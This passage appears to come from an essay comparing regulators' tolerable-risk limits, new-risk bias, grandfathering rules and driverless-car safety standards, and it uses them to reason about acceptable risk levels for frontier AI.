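The agreement among bodies that regulate such different things is less impressive than it looks, because they don't all use the figure for the same purpose. In the Netherlands, one in a million is the most risk that a plant may impose on a neighbour. In Britain, it is the level below which HSE stops asking for improvements, and the maximum is a hundred times higher. A factory that exposed a neighbour to a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year would be ten times over the Dutch limit, but it could be tolerable in Britain if the operator had made the risk ALARP. Kelly's complaint about American cancer limits, that regulators had turned a negligible risk into a maximum, applies here too.

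Many regulators also chose other numbers. Hong Kong allows a hazardous plant to impose a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, and Queensland allows 1 in 20,000 at the boundary of a new site. Some American limits on cancer risk are much stricter, at about 1 in 70 million a year. The highest single limit in the survey is therefore about 3,500 times the lowest, though many of the limits are close to the middle of that range.

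### Did regulators copy one another?

Koessler and colleagues write that most regulators "appear to have" copied their limits, and they call the shared figure a "potential result" of the copying. They describe their review as non-systematic. Their claim is an inference rather than a documented history, but other documents support it.

British nuclear regulation is the clearest case. HSE wrote its framework for reactors and then applied it to other industries, where the 2001 version is now widely used, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. ONR says its own decision-making is linked to that 2001 document. Counting HSE, ONR and a British chemical company as three separate endorsements of one in a million would count the same decision three times.

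Sandia National Laboratories also drew on existing limits when it recommended that railway regulators use those in NFPA 59A, an American standard for plants that handle liquefied natural gas. It defended the choice partly on the grounds that these limits fall in the middle of those used elsewhere and are similar to HSE's. If the railway regulators took this advice, they would appear in the next survey as another regulator in agreement, although the agreement would come partly from copying.

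Regulators could also have reached similar numbers independently. HSE reasoned from everyday dangers such as traffic and electricity, and people in other rich countries face much the same ones. Regulators also like round numbers, and one in a million is the only power of ten between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, so several regulators with roughly the same risk in mind could easily have chosen the same figure. An exact match is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that regulators copied each other or that they agree precisely.

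HSE received over 150 responses to the draft of its 2001 document and reported that they identified no area where the criteria would cause difficulties. This gives the British limits some support, regardless of who else copied them. The overlap between countries is reasonable evidence that an added risk of one in a million a year is small. It is much weaker evidence for any particular maximum risk that a company may impose on people, because the British and Dutch limits differ by a factor of 100.

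### F-N lines and their slopes

HSE's F-N criterion, which limits the risk of accidents that kill many people at once, consists of a single point. HSE regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

To turn that marker into a line, one has to choose a slope. The simplest choice is a slope of −1, which the British limits for transporting dangerous goods also have. It means that ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer:

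1. Multiplying 50 deaths by 1 in 5,000 gives 0.01.
2. The highest tolerable frequency for an accident that kills *N* or more people is then 0.01/*N* a year.
3. For 100 deaths this comes to 1 in 10,000 a year, and for 1,000 deaths to 1 in 100,000.

The Dutch limit for fixed installations is 0.001/*N*² per year, a slope of −2, so a tenfold rise in deaths cuts the tolerable frequency a hundredfold. An accident that kills ten people may happen at most once in 100,000 years, one that kills 100 once in 10 million years, and one that kills 1,000 once in a billion years.

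The slope reflects how much worse a regulator considers it for people to die together. With a slope of −1, the number of deaths multiplied by the tolerable frequency is the same for accidents of every size, so the regulator treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as equal to 1,000 accidents that kill one each. Under the Dutch rule, that product is a hundred times smaller for an accident that kills 1,000 than for one that kills ten. A steeper line makes sense if large disasters do extra damage to society, as HSE believed. Its drawback is that money spent preventing one large accident might have saved more people if spent preventing small ones.

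HSE took its marker from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. It had studied the risk of a major accident there, and ministers judged the risk that remained after safety improvements to be just tolerable. But the 1992 document puts the risk of an accident at Canvey with more than 1,500 casualties at 1 in 5,000 a year, while the marker applies the same frequency to 50 deaths. "Casualties" may include the injured, which could explain some of the difference. If all 1,500 were deaths, a line through the Canvey figure would allow accidents 30 times as often as a line through HSE's marker.

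HSE also warned that the marker applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. If it can't safely be applied to dams, it is a poor basis for an AI limit. HSE had said in 1992 that society might reasonably demand a lower risk where it has some choice about accepting the hazard. Its example was nuclear power, but the point would also apply to frontier AI.

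### The limits for 1,000 deaths

Koessler and colleagues cite the Sandia survey for the claim that acceptable frequencies for an accident killing 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. The first figure, which they give as Britain's limit for transporting dangerous goods, seems to be a mistake. The survey's formula is 0.0001/*N*, where *N* is the number of deaths, which gives 1 in 10 million. The second figure, for Switzerland, is correct. The two countries' lines for acceptable risk are therefore 10,000 times apart, not 100,000. Their lines for unacceptable risk, 1 in 10,000 for Britain and 1 in a billion for Switzerland, do differ by a factor of 100,000.

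Part of that gap arises because the British limit covers a whole community near a road, railway or port, while the Swiss limit covers one installation or 100 metres of road tunnel. Ten kilometres of tunnel contain a hundred such sections, and if each just met the Swiss limit, the total risk would be 1 in 10 million a year. The British figure would then be 1,000 times higher instead of 100,000 times higher.

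Comparing only rules for single industrial sites avoids most of this problem. The table gives the highest tolerable yearly risk under six such rules, and extends HSE's marker along a line with a slope of −1.

| | One member of the public | 10 or more deaths | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (HSE) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
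| NFPA 59A (gas plants) | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| Hong Kong | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| Belgium | 1 in a million (homes) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |
| Switzerland | none in the survey | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |

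The loosest and strictest limits on individual risk differ by a factor of 100, and so do the limits for accidents that kill ten people. The factor rises to 1,000 for accidents that kill 100 people and 10,000 for those that kill 1,000, because the regulators' limit lines have different slopes. Leaving out the British row, which depends on an assumed slope, makes each of the factors for accidents ten times smaller, but they still rise at the same rate.

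Some of the lines also end at a maximum number of deaths. Belgium and Hong Kong forbid any accident that would kill more than 1,000 people, however unlikely, and the Swiss line for unacceptable risk ends at 10,000 deaths. Sandia points out that such a ban sets the permitted frequency at zero, which a company may be unable to prove. Applied literally to AI, the Belgian rule would prohibit any system with even a tiny chance of killing more than 1,000 people.

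These rules were written for accidents far smaller than an AI catastrophe that killed millions. If someone extended the British and Dutch lines to cover such a catastrophe, the gap between them would grow tenfold with every tenfold rise in deaths. By eight billion deaths, the choice of slope would affect the limit far more than the choice of starting point.

The limits on individual risk don't have this problem. No limit in the table allows a company to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000, and Hubinger's estimate for AI is far higher than that. Regulators' disagreement about slopes therefore matters only to someone who thinks the risk from AI is already below 1 in 10,000 and wants to know whether that is low enough.

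## Older and newer hazards: stricter rules for what is new

Britain's benchmark for a new nuclear power station is ten times stricter than its limit for large industrial plants in general. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, argued that American law is stricter on new hazards than on old ones almost everywhere, and that this makes people less safe. New-risk bias is the tendency to regulate new hazards more strictly than older ones that are as dangerous or worse. If this bias is common, some of the strict limits that people borrow for AI may be strict only because the hazard was new when regulators first addressed it.

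### Gatekeepers and exorcists

Huber observed that Congress usually tells agencies to "screen" new hazards and to "set standards" for old ones. Screening requires a company to get permission before it sells a product, while standard setting lets it carry on until an agency orders a change. He called the agencies that screen gatekeepers and those that set standards exorcists, because the latter remove hazards that are already present.

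| | Old hazards (standard setting) | New hazards (screening) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to start the process | the agency | the company |
| What someone must prove | the agency must prove harm | the company must prove safety |
| Who pays for the research | the agency | the company |
| Who bears the cost of delay | the public | the company |
| Whether cost limits the rule | almost always | rarely |
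| Examples | cars, coal, workplace chemicals | aircraft, reactors, food additives |

This difference decided the benzene case, because the Supreme Court treated OSHA as an agency that has to prove harm. The FDA, by contrast, can turn down a food additive because it doesn't know whether the additive is safe.

Limits on older hazards can be much looser than limits on new ones. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld an OSHA limit on cotton dust that, by OSHA's own estimate, would still leave 15% of textile workers with byssinosis, a lung disease. A stricter limit would have cost the industry too much. The FDA would be very unlikely to approve a new sweetener with a similar risk, even if reducing that risk would cost the manufacturer too much.

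Screening also keeps out some safe products. If the tests for a pesticide cost $20 million and the manufacturer expects to make $19 million from it, nobody will submit it for approval. Huber thought the cost of testing favoured pesticides that kill many species over those that kill one pest, because only a large market repays that cost.

He blamed the double standard mainly on politics. Factory owners and customers complain when an agency restricts something they already use. But people who would have benefited from a product that never reached the market don't know what they missed, so Congress assumes that the public loses almost nothing when it is kept out.

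Huber's central objection is that most new products replace something. The FDA took ten years to approve the sweetener aspartame, and it could not legally approve it just for being safer than saccharin, which was already on sale. The United States had also banned another sweetener, cyclamate, while keeping saccharin, and Canada had done the reverse. Whipple (1985), in *Redistributing Risk*, wrote that high-dose animal tests seemed to show that saccharin was the more dangerous of the two. He suspected that American regulators went wrong by considering them separately, several years apart.

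Huber wanted a single agency to compare all the products that do the same job. This would work well if new technologies were "almost uniformly safer than the old ones they replace", as he claimed, but he supported that claim with examples rather than a count. Whipple, who agreed with most of Huber's argument, gave a counterexample in which more screening might have helped. In the early 1970s American regulators hurriedly made manufacturers treat children's pyjamas with a fire retardant called TRIS, and about five years later people began to worry that it caused cancer.

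### Power plants under the Clean Air Act

Economists have studied new-risk bias most closely in coal-fired power stations. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006) explain in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* that the New Source Review programme, which began with the 1970 Clean Air Act, required expensive pollution controls on new plants but not on existing ones. Exempting existing plants or products from rules that new ones must meet is called grandfathering.

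The theory was that cleaner plants would soon replace the old ones. But the exemption gave owners a reason to keep old plants running. Suppose an old boiler makes $8 million this year and $1 million less each year as repairs mount, while a new one would make a steady $5 million a year after accounting for its purchase cost. The owner should replace the old boiler in three years. If pollution controls cut the new boiler's profit to $2 million a year, the owner should wait six years.

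An existing plant lost its exemption if its owner made a major modification that increased emissions. Routine maintenance didn't count, but the line between the two was never clear. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reports that several enforcement actions in 1999 accused power companies of passing off major life-extension projects as routine maintenance. The rule could also penalise improvements. If an upgrade let a plant make more electricity from each tonne of coal, the company would probably run the plant more, and the extra running could count as an increase in emissions even if regional pollution fell.

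Owners did keep old plants longer. Stavins reports a study by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, who found that environmental regulation raised the age of plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983. They mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions, perhaps because new coal plants had stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s. Maloney and Brady, using different data, concluded that the delay in replacing plants had harmed the environment. Another study found that scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from smoke, were so expensive to run that utilities cut output at their new plants while running the old ones at full capacity.

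The exemption still had an effect thirty years after the programme began. Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *Still your grandfather's boiler*, used a new dataset of state sulphur rules to separate this effect from that of other regulation. They found that exempt boilers were 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive each year and ran for about 800 more hours a year, roughly an extra month of continuous running. If the exemption cut the share of boilers retiring each year from 4.5% to 3%, 54% would still be running after 20 years instead of 40%.

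Bialek and colleagues estimated that exempt boilers would have emitted a third less sulphur dioxide if they had faced the rules for new ones. They put the damage from about 500 boilers at up to $65 billion a year, which they describe as a back-of-the-envelope estimate. They published a revised version of the study in 2025.

Cars had the same problem for a shorter time, because people scrap cars much sooner than power stations. When the government tightened emissions standards for new cars in 1981, sales fell by 2% to 5% over five years because drivers held on to their old cars. In an analysis that Stavins describes, total carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1% for the first four years, but by 1990 they were 4.5% lower than they would have been without the new standards.

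These studies support only part of Huber's case. They show that different rules for old and new plants did harm, but equal treatment could mean stricter rules for old plants just as easily as looser rules for new ones. The estimate of a third less pollution assumes that old boilers had to meet the strict rules. In 2003 the National Academy of Public Administration recommended ending grandfathering, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, an environmental advocacy group unlikely to have wanted looser rules. Stavins preferred to cap total emissions and let plants trade permits, which would give the owners of old and new plants the same reason to cut pollution.

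Owners have a fair case for some time to adjust, because they built their plants under different rules and adding controls later often costs more. But thirty years is a long time, and Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argue that fairness can't justify exemptions without significant limits.

### Synthetic and natural chemicals

Regulators may also be biased in choosing which chemicals to control. In *Carcinogen Regulation*, Viscusi (1995) found that the severity of the risk had very little influence on these decisions, which depended mainly on whether the chemical was synthetic or natural.

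Viscusi's 2006 survey gives figures from a related analysis, published in 1998, of chemicals in a database of cancer-causing potency:

| | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals in the sample | 267 | 98 |
| Share that did not cause cancer | 50% | 52% |
| Share that the FDA regulated | 47% | 34% |

The synthetic and natural groups were about equally likely to contain carcinogens, and Viscusi adds that the synthetic chemicals were less carcinogenic overall. If the FDA had regulated synthetic chemicals at the same rate as natural ones, it would have regulated about 91 of them instead of about 125. This bias is substantial, though the FDA still left more than half of the synthetic chemicals unregulated.

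This seems to contradict Travis and colleagues, who found that the size of the risk predicted agencies' decisions quite well. But they looked only at chemicals whose risk an agency had already estimated. Agencies could treat those chemicals consistently and still be biased in choosing which chemicals to assess.

Viscusi's finding is also only indirect evidence of new-risk bias, because synthetic chemicals aren't necessarily new. Saccharin, for example, is more than a century old. Viscusi explains the bias by ambiguity aversion, people's dislike of odds they don't know. Many people, for instance, would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, even if they have no reason to expect fewer red balls in the second urn. Viscusi considers this irrational and thinks it has spread from the public to government.

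Few risks are as ambiguous as the risk of extinction from AI, so if Viscusi is right, people will tend to demand stricter rules for AI than their own best estimates justify. But not knowing the odds can also be a good reason to wait if waiting would help people learn them, just as it would be sensible to look inside the second urn before betting, if that were allowed.

### New hazards that escape regulation

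Other legal scholars think American regulators are too slow to deal with new hazards. Wansley, in *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), argues that agencies predictably act too late. Before an agency can make a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, respond to comments, show that the benefits justify the costs, and be ready to defend its reasoning in court. It often lacks the facts to do any of this for a new technology, and companies can delay it further by flooding it with comments that it has to answer. While the agency waits for evidence, the industry grows and organises, and customers get used to the product. By the time the evidence arrives, the industry is powerful enough to block the rule.

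Wansley's main examples are e-cigarettes and fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock. He admits that he can't prove the general claim in the abstract and has to rely on cases. Huber relied on cases too, and both could be right. Drugs, food additives and reactors all need approval under laws that put the burden of proof on the company. When a new hazard arrives without such a law, an agency has to build a case against it, much as it would for an old hazard. The strictness Huber noticed therefore comes from licensing laws, which may not cover a new technology. A frontier AI company that can release a model without anyone's permission is in much the same position as the early makers of e-cigarettes.

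Environmental law gives Wansley more support. Percival (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Precautionary Principle?*, argues that American policy has aspired to precaution but has mostly reacted to harm. Governments have rarely imposed strict rules on a danger that was still entirely theoretical. His most prominent example of such rules is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. He thinks the history of human exposure to lead and asbestos shows why regulators should look for serious threats instead of waiting for them.

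Asbestos, an old hazard, also fits Huber's account. Viscusi describes its early regulation as comparatively lax, although the risks were substantial and companies could have reduced them at modest cost. Rothschild (2023) wrote in *Unreasonable Risk* that the vast majority of the chemicals Americans encounter every day have never been tested for safety. Anyone who wants AI regulated as leniently as older hazards would have to explain why society should repeat its experience with asbestos.

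### Which AI systems replace something worse

Huber's objection applies to AI wherever a new system would do a dangerous job more safely. Examples include driverless cars and systems that spot tumours more reliably than a tired radiologist. If driverless cars crash less than people do, any delay in introducing them would lead to more deaths. In such cases a regulator should compare the system with the people or machines it would replace, and a rule that demanded near-perfection would do harm.

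Some AI models also replace older ones. If a government required expensive tests for new models and exempted those already in use, companies could keep selling an old model that was easier to misuse. They would probably argue about whether an update created a new model, as power companies did about maintenance.

But this problem should be milder for AI than it was for coal. Stavins expects grandfathering to do the most damage when equipment lasts a long time and newer versions are much cleaner. AI companies replace their models far more often than utilities replace boilers. A new model may also be more dangerous than the old one because it is more capable. If so, a rule that kept the old model in use longer would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

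It is much harder to find an existing risk that the risk of extinction from AI would replace. A capable AI system might help to deflect an asteroid, but on Russell's figure, the risk of extinction from asteroids is only about 1 in 100 million a year. A 1% yearly risk from AI would be a million times larger. AI might also reduce the danger from pandemics or nuclear war, but to justify the risk from AI on those grounds, someone would need to show that those dangers were at least as large as the one AI added, and that AI would actually remove them.

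A company could instead argue that its model replaces a rival's riskier one. Huber's test would allow that comparison if the rival's model disappeared. If both companies released their models, the public would face both risks.

Huber would probably object to giving extinction a special category. He thought agencies should add up the harm, and that treating rare catastrophes differently from common accidents would lead to paralysis. But adding up the harm doesn't help the case for AI much at the risk levels in Hubinger's estimate. A 1% yearly chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths a year. About 62 million people now die each year from all causes, based on Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Even an AI system that prevented all of those deaths would leave the expected yearly total higher than before. Bostrom gets a more favourable answer because people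 in his model face the risk only once, and the survivors then live for centuries.

At lower levels of risk, AI can prevent more deaths than it is expected to cause. If the yearly chance of extinction were 1 in 100,000, the expected toll would be 80,000 deaths a year, and a system that cured one common cancer might prevent more than that. A person who counts only expected deaths could reasonably approve that system, but others could still refuse because they care about future generations or think extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths.

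### Reasons to be stricter at the start

One defence of strict entry rules is that precautions cost less before people depend on a technology. Stavins accepts this for pollution controls, which often cost less to build into a new plant than to add to an old one, though he warns that the saving may be short-lived if the rule delays new plants. Wansley's account adds a political reason, because an industry is easier to regulate before it can fight back. The same probably holds for AI. A company can design a system so that people can shut it down, but adding this ability would be harder once hospitals and banks relied on the system. A company also can't recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

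Huber answers that keeping a technology out also does harm, even if nobody sees it. He points to drugs that American patients received years after patients elsewhere. This is a good reason to estimate the harm from delaying AI, but it doesn't show that the harm would exceed the benefit.

Irreversibility is a stronger reason for holding new hazards to stricter rules. Huber wrote with some nostalgia about the time when American law mostly dealt with risks through lawsuits after an accident. That system was slow and erratic, but a victim had to prove real harm, and by then the courts knew how useful the product was. It could not deal with a hazard that caused extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

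The Rio Declaration, which 178 nations signed in 1992, makes a similar point about the environment. Its precautionary principle states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The American delegation insisted on the words "cost-effective". Percival stresses that the principle doesn't determine how strict a rule should be. Applied to AI, it would be a reason not to wait for proof of danger, but it wouldn't set a limit on the risk.

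Thin evidence is a more doubtful reason for strict rules. Huber noted that the earlier a government regulates, the less it knows about either the dangers or the benefits. A century before he wrote, people campaigned to ban vaccination, and few of them can have expected it to eventually eradicate smallpox. He also warned that when people see strict rules, they can conclude that the product must be very dangerous and demand even stricter ones. Rules on AI could easily have the same effect.

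Wansley would let agencies temporarily ban a new technology while they run experiments on it, and then either write a rule or lift the ban. This would protect the public without letting ignorance justify a permanent ban. But he doubts that randomised experiments would be feasible or ethical for catastrophic risks, and nobody can run a trial to see how often an AI system causes extinction. A government that paused frontier AI would therefore need to decide in advance what other evidence would be enough to end the pause.

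## Driverless cars: how much safer than people they must be

Road crashes killed 39,345 people in the United States in 2024, or 1.20 for every 100 million miles driven, according to figures given by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues of the driverless taxi company Waymo. Regulators therefore know how dangerous driving already is, and they can measure the danger of the new technology in the same unit. They still disagree about how much safer driverless cars must be.

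### Average drivers and careful ones

Britain's two law commissions, which recommend legal reforms, consulted on three possible standards. A driverless car might have to be:

- safer overall than the average human driver
- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports that everyone who responded wanted driverless cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else.

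French law applies something close to the weakest of these standards to railways and other guided transport. A new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing system that does the same job. Because only overall safety counts, designers may make one danger worse if they reduce another by more. Under such a rule, a driverless car that saved many passengers but killed a few more cyclists could pass. The rule also gets stricter over time, since each safer system becomes the baseline for the next one.

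In Britain, section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, headed *Statement of safety principles*, requires the government to aim for driverless cars that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, because average crash rates include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The government must also aim to make roads safer overall, and its draft principles add that driverless cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

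The draft sets the standard at the lowest level the Act allows. Some people who submitted evidence called that unambitious, but the Department for Transport replied that nobody has defined a higher standard and that requiring one would delay cars that could save lives. A proposed United Nations regulation, which could take effect in early 2027, also uses the careful and competent driver as its standard. The British consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

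The draft sets no numerical safety standard. Officials decided that small British trials couldn't supply enough data to test whether cars met one, and that crash statistics would arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a car. They plan to assess behaviour instead, such as whether the car anticipates hazards and obeys traffic law. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Both approaches work only if a car that drives well in tests also crashes less. It is plausible that people who drive well in tests crash less, but software might drive very well for weeks and then fail in a situation that no examiner had thought of.

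Researchers have studied standards that do come with numbers. The table applies them to American roads.

| Standard | Deaths per 100 million miles | Yearly deaths if every vehicle met it |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today's average | 1.20 | 39,345 |
| 10% safer | 1.08 | about 35,400 |
| Four to five times as safe | 0.24 to 0.30 | about 7,900 to 9,800 |
| 90% safer | 0.12 | about 3,900 |

Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) argues that regulators should treat driverless cars like aviation rather than like ordinary cars, because the way America has regulated ordinary cars has allowed more than four million deaths. Matching aviation's death rate would mean something close to the last row. If cars average 30 miles an hour, a car that is 90% safer than today's average would be involved in about one death per 28 million hours of driving, while airlines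 have about one death per 27 million passenger-hours. The comparison is rough, since the road figure includes pedestrian deaths and counts the vehicle's hours rather than each passenger's.

### How much safety people ask for

The figure of four to five times comes from Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, who surveyed 499 people in China. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, describe the method in detail and repeat it with 549 people in South Korea:

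1. Interviewers asked about half the participants to consider ordinary cars and the other half to consider driverless ones.
2. Each person saw a series of yearly death rates, from 1 in 1,000 people to 1 in 10 million, and rated how acceptable each one was.
3. The researchers worked out the death rate that a given share of each group would accept, then divided the rate for ordinary cars by the rate for driverless cars.

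For deaths, the ratio averaged 4.7 in China and 5.5 in South Korea. But the participants also rejected the risk that ordinary cars already pose:

| Yearly risk of death | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Actual risk from traffic | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 11,800 |
| Half would accept from ordinary cars | 1 in 480,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Half would accept from driverless cars | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 450,000 |

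So "four to five times as safe" compares two hypothetical answers, neither of which is close to the risk on real roads. Applying the ratio to the worldwide death rate of 17.4 per 100,000 gives a limit of about three to five per 100,000, as in ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride*. Half of the Chinese participants wanted a rate at least 60 times lower than that. Their figure, 1 in 2 million, is also the NRC's limit on accidental death near a reactor. Liu and colleagues, who report both results, call the looser limit "tolerable" and the stricter one "broadly acceptable", much as HSE does. The looser limit is a better guide to what people will put up with, since almost everyone keeps using roads they say are far too dangerous.

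People seem to accept less risk from driverless cars than from human drivers partly because they trust them less. Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a ride with either a taxi driver or a driverless car, each with average safety. The students accepted less risk from the driverless car, and their lower trust in it explained this better than fear did.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, looked for other reasons in three studies of Americans. In the first, with 1,745 people, only 11% would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The typical participant thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove the way they did. The more highly people rated their own driving, the safer they required the car to be. In a second study, 896 people ranked themselves against other drivers, and the typical participant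 rated themselves safer than 76% of them.

The third study tested whether correcting this overconfidence would make people less demanding. Shariff and colleagues told half of 1,925 participants that most people wrongly think they drive better than average. Those people then ranked themselves about 12 percentage points lower and became less demanding of human drivers who might give them a lift, but not significantly less demanding of driverless cars. On average, participants wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

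This is good evidence that people hold machines to a higher standard, though it doesn't show that the whole demand is irrational. A sober, attentive driver would gain nothing from a car only slightly safer than the average driver, since that average includes drunk drivers. The studies also asked mostly about riding in a driverless car. Someone might refuse to ride in one and still think it should be legal, or might want it banned because it could run over their child.

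More recent British research found that the wording of the standard matters. In six workshops commissioned by the Department for Transport, people were more willing to accept the "careful and competent" standard once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that promising more than that standard could significantly raise support. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected these cars to be flawless while accepting how many people human drivers kill. If he is right, driverless cars are a clear case of new-risk bias.

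### The crash record so far

The best independent evidence on driverless cars is a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The study covered about 50 million driverless miles, with 64 crashes, and 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years (Carrier Management, 2026).

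Waymo publishes its own comparison, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The table gives crashes per million miles. The rates in the first row are calculated from the totals in the institute's study, and the other rows come from Waymo.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any that people would report to the police | 1.3 | 4.0 | 68% fewer |
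| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row amounts to about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo takes its human crash rates from police records in the counties where it operates, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, Waymo's advantage on injuries would fall from 82% to about 74%. The institute found 81% fewer injury crashes, so the company's figure doesn't seem exaggerated.

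The results vary more by city. The institute found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Some of Waymo's advantage depends on other people's driving. According to *Rise of the machines*, the abstract of the institute's study, Waymo's rate of rear-ending other vehicles was 91% lower than that of human drivers, while its rate of being rear-ended was 40% lower.

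We can conclude little from this about other companies, because the institute could get mileage only for Waymo. The cars also haven't driven in much snow, and Waymo can't yet adjust the figures for the time of day. The cars keep to city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

It is especially hard to tell from these figures whether Waymo meets Britain's legal standard. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that condition. But this may not matter for serious crashes, because Waymo's rate would be lower than careful drivers' even if they had only a fifth as many serious crashes as average drivers.

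The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than that rate, and a fleet that was only slightly safer would need far more. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating safety by test-driving could take hundreds of billions of miles, and so tens or hundreds of years. So a company can't prove before release that its cars kill fewer people unless it finds another kind of evidence.

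A fleet's good safety record can also go out of date. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that one bad software update could undo the fleet's safety advantage. A programming error can be in every car at once, whereas a human driver's mistake usually affects one car.

### What waiting would cost

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, tried to estimate how many people would die if regulators waited for nearly perfect cars. Two of their scenarios appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017):

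| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% better than the average driver | nearly perfect |
| They account for 80% of miles driven | by 2060 | by 2070 |
| American lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than people by 2035, so from 2040 nearly perfect cars are on sale in both scenarios. Early release keeps saving more lives after that mainly because people have already had 20 years to switch. The small safety advantage at the start contributes much less. If driverless cars made up a tenth of traffic and were 10% safer, they would prevent only 1% of road deaths.

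Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and releasing driverless cars early saved more lives over the long term in all of them. But as Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, the model calculates deaths from assumptions the user supplies about how fast the cars improve, how quickly people adopt them, how much more people travel and how safe ordinary cars become.

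The claim that waiting causes extra deaths depends mainly on two assumptions. One is that the cars need wide use to improve quickly. The summary of *The Enemy of Good*, the full report, says waiting might cause no extra deaths if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread use, but calls this implausible. Waymo's record makes it look more plausible. Its cars have reached 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after driving, in total, about 1/12,000 of the miles Americans drive in a single year. Waymo isn't quite a counterexample, because its cars learned on public roads and in only a few cities, but its record suggests that a limited release can provide much of the learning.

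The other assumption is that people keep buying the cars after early crashes. Kalra herself thought a backlash against even a fairly safe car might halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. She concluded that the right time for release probably lay between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a driverless vehicle company, and said this had not influenced the research.

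The model also has the uncomfortable implication that, if only the total number of deaths matters, it could be right to release cars that are more dangerous than people, as long as they improve quickly enough. The people they killed in the first few years would mostly not be the people they saved later. British law would rule this out, because each authorised car has to be as safe as a careful driver from the start.

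*AI vs. Human Drivers*, a post by the security expert Schneier, includes a related objection, that a company testing a cancer drug can't excuse deaths in its trial by saying that people would die of cancer anyway. That is true, but drug regulators do allow risky trials on a few consenting patients. A driverless car company can start small too, but it can't ask every pedestrian for permission. This seems a good reason to require the cars to be clearly safer than human drivers before release, though not to wait until they are perfect. The journalist Zipper (2026) is also sceptical of the claim that rules that delay these cars are in effect killing people.

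### The objection to human baselines

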